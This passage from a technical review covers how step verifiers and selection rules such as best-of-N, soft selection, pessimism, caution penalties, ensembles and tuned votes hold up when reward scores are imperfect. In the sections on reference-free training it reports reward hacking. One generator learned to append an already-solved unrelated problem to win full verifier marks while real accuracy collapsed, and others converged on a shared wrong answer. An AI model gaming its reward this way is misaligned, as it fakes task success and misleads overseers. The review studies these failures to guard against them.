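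These labels are more useful for choosing which partial solution to continue in verifier-guided search than for training a verifier to find errors. The last step has no continuation, so its label records only whether the final answer matches the reference.

### Training a step verifier without references

A language model can also label a solution's steps by reading them, with or without the reference answer. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. It trained 14-billion-parameter verifiers on Qwen3-32B's step labels for about 64,000 solutions, then measured how well each verifier found the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

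| How the training labels were made | F1 score |
|---|---|
| One check of each solution, no reference | 63.9 |
| Check with the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Majority vote on each step over 16 checks, no reference | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues argue that the reference draws the labeling model's attention to the final answer, so the model passes flawed steps when the answer is right and rejects sound ones when the answer is wrong. This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. The reference-guided labels beat the labels from a single check without a reference, so the reference helped overall. The labels that beat the reference-guided ones came from a vote over 16 checks without a reference. A fairer test would compare them with a vote over 16 checks that used the reference.

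Repeated checking has a clearer benefit. On 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, a vote over repeated checks agreed with their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Pandit and colleagues had found that voting over quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B didn't help, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the task.

Reward hacking can still happen without a reference answer. Rahman and colleagues also trained a generator by rewarding agreement among its own answers. For each problem, the generator wrote 16 solutions, and the most common answer was used as the reference. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on real references, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority voting at inference can't cause this collapse, because the generator doesn't learn from the vote.

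The best generator trained with a step verifier as its reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one that learned from real references. But the verifier had 14 billion parameters and learned from a 32-billion-parameter model, so it may have passed on knowledge that a bare reference answer doesn't contain. The method also required restrictions on the format of solutions. Without them, the generator learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The verifier judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.

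### Learning from a language model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues go further and use neither step labels nor reference answers. Their method inserts a plus sign after each step that it supposes to be correct and a minus sign after the first supposed error. It then looks up how probable a language model finds those signs. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a given step, the score for a first error at step j is

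ln p⁻ at step j + the sum of ln p⁺ over all earlier steps

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 at those steps. The probability that the first error is at step two is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability is 0.10 for step one, 0.11 for step three and 0.25 for no error, so the first error is most likely at step two.

The method scores several solutions together, so that the signs in earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. But the joint score could become very high when every solution had the same label, regardless of where the real errors were, so the researchers had to add a correction. They then trained a verifier to predict error positions with high joint scores.

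The resulting verifier found errors better than the same language model did when it scored each solution separately. Its F1 score on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench was 42.7, compared with 29.4. Gadetsky and colleagues also compared it with an otherwise similar verifier trained on human step labels. When choosing among eight solutions on three mathematics benchmarks, their verifier averaged 60.1% and the one trained on human labels averaged 60.0%.

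That near tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test barely separates good verifiers from bad ones, like the one by Song and colleagues. All ten step verifiers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although a perfect choice would have reached 69.1%. The new verifier helped more clearly in tests with up to 256 candidates, where search with it beat majority voting by 6.9 points for a generator with 1 billion parameters. Majority voting was harder to beat with larger generators.

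Human labels didn't make a verifier safer to train against, either. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter generator with the human-labeled verifier as its only reward, training collapsed within 50 iterations, whereas training with the unsupervised verifier finished with no sign of reward hacking. A different generator learned to exploit both verifiers, and the researchers haven't fully explained why the unsupervised one is more robust.

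### Testing a verifier on questions with known answers

Developers can use reference answers to test a verifier even if it was trained without them. They can draw candidates for questions with known answers, have the verifier select one for each question, and count how often the selection matches the reference. Repeating this with different numbers of candidates (N) shows whether accuracy keeps rising, levels off or falls, which helps them choose N. The test questions and the generator should resemble those in real use, since a verifier can improve one generator's results and worsen another's.

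The judge that compares answers with the references must also be much more accurate than the verifier being tested. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are correct, and a verifier accepts all 500 correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. A judge that is right 95% of the time labels 25 of the correct candidates wrong. The verifier accepted all 25, so they count as false positives, and its measured false positive rate is about 6% instead of 1%. The developer might discard an excellent verifier because of the judge's mistakes. Numerical questions reduce this risk because a program can compare most answers exactly.

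### What a matching answer leaves unchecked

Unlike a proof checker, a comparison of final answers doesn't test the reasoning. On ProcessBench's hardest problems, many solutions whose final answers matched the reference contained a wrong step. A match is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a question has four options, and a generator solves it properly 10% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. It is right 32.5% of the time, but only about 31% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. Even a generator that always guessed would have a 99.7% chance of picking the correct option at least once in 20 attempts. Coverage on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor measure of what a generator can solve, and a verifier that learns from matching answers may learn to approve guesses.

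Yan and colleagues left proofs and other open-ended questions out of VerifyBench because these questions have no final answer to match. A reference proof could show one valid method, but a correct candidate proof might use another.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found a faulty reference answer in GSM8K, one of the most widely used datasets in this field. A verifier that relies on a faulty reference rejects every correct candidate and accepts only wrong ones that match it. Drawing more candidates raises the chance of such a match, which counts the question as solved.

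Other references are right at first but go out of date. The reference in the football example was correct only until the two teams next played each other. After that match, a judge that faithfully compared answers with the reference would reject the correct date.

Faulty references also limit how precisely developers can measure a good verifier's accuracy. If 1% of the references in a test set are wrong, a system that always returned the true answer would score 99%. A system that scored higher would have to match some of the faulty references.

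## Which selection rules hold up when the verifier is imperfect?

Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring candidate, so the simplest protection against verifier errors is to draw fewer candidates. But developers rarely know which N gives the best quality, and a small N also misses correct answers that the generator seldom produces. Other rules keep a large pool and the same verifier but use the scores differently.

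### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-N draws and scores N candidates, then picks one at random, favoring high scores. A candidate with score r gets a weight of e^(λr), and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then λ = 5 gives them chances of about 57%, 35% and 8%. With λ = 0, all three are equally likely, which is no better than drawing a single answer. With λ = 50, the top candidate is picked over 99% of the time, so the rule is almost the same as best-of-N.

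The random choice limits how much an overrated answer can gain. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the generator. If the scores are percentiles, soft best-of-N with λ = 5 makes the highest-scoring answers only about five times as likely, however many candidates it draws. In the earlier example where everything above the 95th percentile is worthless, the rules compare as follows, with a very large pool for the soft rule:

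| Rule | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| One unselected answer | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.04 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 4.5 | 0.59 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 20 | 0.33 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 50 | 0.08 |

Soft selection does no better here than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Its advantage is that extra candidates no longer make the result worse, but setting λ too high does the same damage as setting N too large. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

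Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which closely approximates soft best-of-N with an unlimited pool but takes less computation. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. They calculate that the KL divergence between the two methods' output distributions is less than 0.007 when both have the same average score. In the example, an average of 4.5 candidates gives an expected quality of 0.60.

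### Finding the right strength

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, sets N, λ or μ using a sample of candidates with known true scores. It converts the verifier's scores to percentiles, then solves for the setting at which slightly harder selection would neither raise nor lower average true quality. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers that the rule returns. For best-of-N, it solves

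∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

where Q(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, and rounds N to a whole number. In the 95th-percentile example the solution is 3.94, which rounds to the correct answer of four.

The method relies on the claim that quality has at most one turning point. The earlier counterexample showed that it can have several, in which case the method might choose a setting where quality is at a low point or a minor peak. Developers can avoid this by using the same data to calculate expected quality at every setting and choosing the best one.

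Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuned selection on their 60,000 responses to one prompt, after making the proxy scores of the top responses misleading. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were around 50 or more candidates.

Their second experiment used trained proxies. A reward model based on human preferences supplied the true scores. Much smaller proxies learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. The proxies then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true score rose and then fell under best-of-N, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. When a proxy disagreed with the true scores throughout, the best λ was zero, which means no selection. The researchers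 appear to have chosen the settings using the same true scores they report, so the experiment shows that good settings exist but not how well they would work on new prompts.

In the robot-control study from the opening section, Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection, with a physics simulator as the verifier. They deliberately introduced errors into the simulator and used it to choose among 75 possible actions at a time. The table gives the share of 600 episodes in which the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. Without selection, that share was 43.8%.

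| Error in the simulator | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Object positions are noisy | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The gains are modest, and each type of error had a different best setting, which the researchers picked using the same episodes. Best-of-75 with an error-free simulator reached 49.8%, less than soft selection reached with two of the faulty simulators. So either luck affected the results or soft selection corrected for more than the simulator's errors. The verifier scores only the next five control steps, so even an accurate score is an imperfect guide to whether the robot will finish the task.

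### Limiting how far the output can move

Huang and colleagues designed their alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, to come with a guarantee. It has a parameter β that controls how cautious it is, and works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of (score − c)/β, or zero if its score is below c. Choose the cutoff c so that the weights average 1.
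3. Go through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

If three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7 and the weights are 2, 1 and 0. The target probabilities of returning each candidate are therefore two-thirds, one-third and zero. With β = 0.5, they are 44%, 38% and 18%.

The weights increase linearly with the score, whereas soft best-of-N's weights increase exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the method can make an answer at most about 1/β times as likely as it was under the generator. N affects only how accurately the method follows its target distribution, so a larger N doesn't make selection greedier.

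Like the limits for best-of-N, the guarantee depends on the verifier's typical error ε and the coverage coefficient C, which is higher when good answers are rarer. The loss in quality compared with a better source of answers is at most about

√(C ε²) + βC + ε²/β

leaving out constants. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound for any selection method up to a constant. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, β is 0.001 and each term is 0.1, but the method needs at least 1,000 or so candidates. With ε = 0.1, each term is 1, the entire quality scale, so the guarantee promises nothing. Developers also don't know C or ε exactly, so in practice they have to tune β.

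Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

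With the weakest reward model, the method prevented a loss but gained almost nothing over a single answer. With the two strongest, it matched best-of-N or did slightly worse. The new method also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers used its best β but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They note that many of the differences across all their tasks weren't statistically significant. The clearest benefit is that the method's accuracy stayed nearly steady as N grew, which makes tuning easier.

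### Marking down unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism limits every departure from the generator's usual output, whether or not the verifier is wrong about it. *From Curiosity to Caution*, from April 2026, criticizes this as too conservative and instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. The method, called caution, has three steps:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the generator, run them through the reward model, and record the reward model's internal features.
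2. Train a small second network to predict those features.
3. For each new candidate, subtract a penalty proportional to the second network's prediction error, and return the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

The second network should predict well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones. Training it requires questions and sampled answers but no correctness labels.

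The researchers trained this network on GSM8K. They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and the OASST reward model, using up to N = 512 candidates. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score only | 79.3 / 71.5% | 11.5 / 8.5% | 17.3 / 1.7% |
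| Reward score with caution | 82.6 / 81.1% | 12.3 / 10.1% | 18.5 / 11.0% |
| Caution penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3% | 13.6 / 11.9% | 22.9 / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about three points, so it helped more than a smaller N would have. Results varied little across moderate penalty strengths. A more accurate second network made selection slightly worse because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

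The rule in the last row ignores the reward score and picks the most familiar-looking answer, yet it worked nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding odd answers rather than from using the verifier better.

Formatting may explain part of it too. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. The paper suggests the penalty was high because the solution didn't present its answer in the required format. The MATH-500 accuracies are also suspiciously low. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured 22.6% for single answers from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Different prompts or rules for reading the final answer could explain the gap. If formatting errors were common, a method that detects unusual formatting would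 look better here than it would elsewhere.

### Using several verifiers

Comparing scores from several verifiers can also reveal an inflated score. In an ensemble, several reward models score every candidate, and the selection rule picks the one with the highest average score or, more cautiously, the highest minimum score. Suppose three reward models give an odd answer scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.50 and a sound answer scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. The first model alone would select the odd answer, but the sound answer has both the higher average and the higher minimum.

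This works only if the reward models make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyze the choice between one right and one wrong answer when every verifier is equally good and their errors are normally distributed. If a single verifier chooses correctly 84% of the time, their formula gives these accuracies for an ensemble:

| Correlation between verifiers | 4 verifiers | 10 verifiers | Unlimited |
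|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.9 | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.4% |

Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, are likely to have strongly correlated errors. This fits a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *From Curiosity to Caution*, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

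Wang and colleagues give each model its own weight instead of taking a plain average, and they tune the weights on questions with true scores or reference answers. The scores can include the generator's probability for an answer. A weight can be negative, which is useful if a verifier tends to score worse answers higher. They report that tuned weights made selection more robust in visual question answering and mathematics.

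The robot study, which shares three authors with that paper, found less consistent benefits from tuning the balance between safety and task progress. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, tuning raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of tasks near human hands, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across all 57 cases held out from tuning. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, tuning made both safety and task completion worse.

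### Combining scores with votes

Weighted voting protects against a single overrated answer, but it counts repetition as support even when every copy scores badly. Twenty candidates that share an answer and score 0.1 each add up to 2.0, which beats two candidates that score 0.9. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive a rule in which low scores count against an answer. Each candidate adds this weight to its answer's total:

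ln(how common its score is among correct candidates / how common it is among wrong ones) + ln(q(m − 1)/(1 − q))

Here q is the generator's chance of being right on the question, and m is the number of different answers in the pool. If q = 0.4 and m = 4, the second term is ln 2, or 0.69. A score that is twice as common among wrong candidates as among correct ones contributes −0.69, so that candidate's vote has a weight of zero. A score that is three times as common among correct candidates contributes 1.10, so the vote has a weight of 1.79.

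Nobody knows these quantities for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues use a simpler weight, ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(b/(1 − b)), for a candidate with score r. Candidates that score below b count against their answer. The researchers tuned b on 1,000 questions with known answers, separately for each pairing of generator and verifier. They then tested the rule on other questions from the same mathematics collection, with 32 candidates per question. The table averages accuracy over five generators:

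| Step verifier | Best-of-32 | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Tuned vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on PRM800K | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 57.1% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama, Mistral data | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama, DeepSeek data | 58.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The tuned vote had the highest average with every verifier. Best-of-32 did worse than a majority vote with the first verifier but nearly matched the tuned vote with the last. A majority vote doesn't use the verifier, so its accuracy should be the same in every row. The different figure for Skywork suggests that its row uses different answers or questions and can't be reliably compared with the others.

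*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discards answers that appear too rarely among the candidates, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. This helps because a verifier can't be badly wrong about a common answer without having a large average error. If the verifier's root-mean-square error is ε and an answer makes up a share f of the generator's output, the error in that answer's score is at most ε/√f. With ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.2 for an answer that the generator gives a quarter of the time, but it could be 1 for an answer that it gives once in 100. Di and colleagues prove that, with this filter, quality doesn't deteriorate as the number of candidates grows, and they report better results than best-of-N and majority voting on mathematics problems. However, the filter also discards correct answers that are rare, which limits the benefit of a large pool on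 hard problems.

They also prove that weighted voting can fail even if every score is exactly right. Suppose the best answer has a quality of 1 and makes up 10% of candidates, while a mediocre answer has a quality of 0.5 and makes up 30%. When votes are weighted by quality, the mediocre answer wins by 0.15 to 0.10. This failure can't happen when wrong answers score exactly zero.

Other methods combine scores and agreement in a different order. *Chronos* (2026) keeps only the top-scoring share of candidates and then takes a weighted vote among them, so a single overrated answer can still be outvoted. *RoBoN* (2025) draws on several generators and builds its pool by favoring candidates that score well and agree with those already in it. Like plain voting, these methods need answers that a program can match with one another.

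### Deciding how many candidates to draw

Park and colleagues found that a step verifier's scores tend to be much too high when read as probabilities of success. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's partial solutions to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, its estimates were off by an average of about 51 percentage points. The average error was 11 points on MATH500, which is closer to the verifier's training data.

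To correct this, the researchers completed partial solutions many times, counted how often the result matched the reference answer, and retrained the verifier's final layer to predict that rate. The new layer predicts a range instead of one number. The range includes a cautious estimate, set so that the true rate should be higher about 90% of the time. This reduced the average error on the AIME problems to about 7 points.

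Rescaling the scores wouldn't change which candidate best-of-N picks, but calibrated scores help in choosing N. If the generator is right with probability p, the number of candidates needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer is ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p). For p = 0.3, that is 13. If the verifier's scores put p at 0.9 instead, the formula gives two, and two candidates would include a correct answer only 51% of the time.

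With calibrated estimates and a limit of 64 candidates, an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator solved 62.2% of MATH500 problems. It used 36% as many samples as best-of-64, which solved 64.4%. With uncalibrated estimates, the system usually drew a single candidate and solved 46.7%.

This saves computation but doesn't protect against reward hacking. The formula assumes the verifier will recognize a correct answer if there is one, and it assigns the most candidates to the hardest problems, where wrong answers most outnumber correct ones. Park and colleagues also suggest having the system say "I don't know" when the estimated chance of success is too low, which might be safer.

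### Mistakes that the generator makes often

Most of these rules work by distrusting unusual answers. That doesn't help when the generator often makes a mistake that the verifier also misses. Suppose 40% of candidates make the same tempting mistake and score 0.90, 20% are correct and score 0.85, and the rest give various other wrong answers and score 0.30. With a large pool, the rules do as follows:

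| Rule | Chance of returning the correct answer |
|---|---|
| One unselected answer | 20% |
| Best-of-N | about 0% |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 5 | 27% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.1 | 27% |
| Majority or weighted vote | about 0% |
| Best-of-Majority | about 0% |
| Caution, if both answers look equally familiar | about 0% |

Soft best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism do better than chance because they avoid the low-scoring answers, but other settings wouldn't help much. The mistake is twice as common as the correct answer and scores higher. Any rule that gives higher-scoring candidates at least as much weight as lower-scoring ones will therefore return the mistake at least twice as often as the correct answer, so it can be right at most a third of the time.

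The theoretical guarantees don't cover this case either. When a common answer has a badly inflated score, the verifier's average error on that question is large, and the guarantees then allow a large loss. The vote by Kuang and colleagues assumes that the generator's wrong answers are all equally likely, which is false when it makes one mistake more often than others.

The robot study shows this limit in practice. The researchers tried a stricter rule that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. When object positions were noisy, the rule still picked unsafe actions in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted all of these actions to be safe, so no rule that used only its predictions could have removed them.

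Tuning a selection rule with true scores can reveal that a verifier is misleading in general. HedgeTune would then set λ to zero, and the weights of Wang and colleagues could turn negative. But if high scores are usually right, a tuned rule still favors high-scoring answers on a question where the scores are wrong. Backtracking has the same limitation if the verifier keeps approving the faulty step. Correcting such a mistake requires new information, such as a verifier with different weaknesses, a program that tests the answer, or retraining on examples of the mistake.

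### What the rules need for tuning

Several of these rules need true scores before use, even though they need none when answering a new question:

| Rule | What the developer sets | Are true scores needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | Yes, to find the peak |
| Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson | λ or μ | Yes |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Yes, in practice |
| Caution | Strength of the penalty | Only to tune the penalty |
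| Majority vote, plain weighted vote | Nothing | No |
| Tuned vote | The score b below which votes count against an answer | Yes |
| Best-of-Majority | How common an answer must be | Yes, to tune the cutoff |
| Ensemble | Nothing, or a weight for each verifier | Only for tuned weights |
| Calibrated choice of N | A new final layer for the verifier | Yes |

For mathematics, the true scores can come from reference answers. For open-ended requests, Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger language model or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. Errors in that model's scores then carry over into the tuned rule.

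It is uncertain how well a tuned setting carries over to new questions. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes, so a λ or N chosen for easy questions could be too high for hard ones. Kuang and colleagues, however, found a small gain when they tuned their vote on one academic subject and tested it on others. It averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for a plain weighted vote and 57.0% for best-of-16, so tuning on a different subject did no harm on average.
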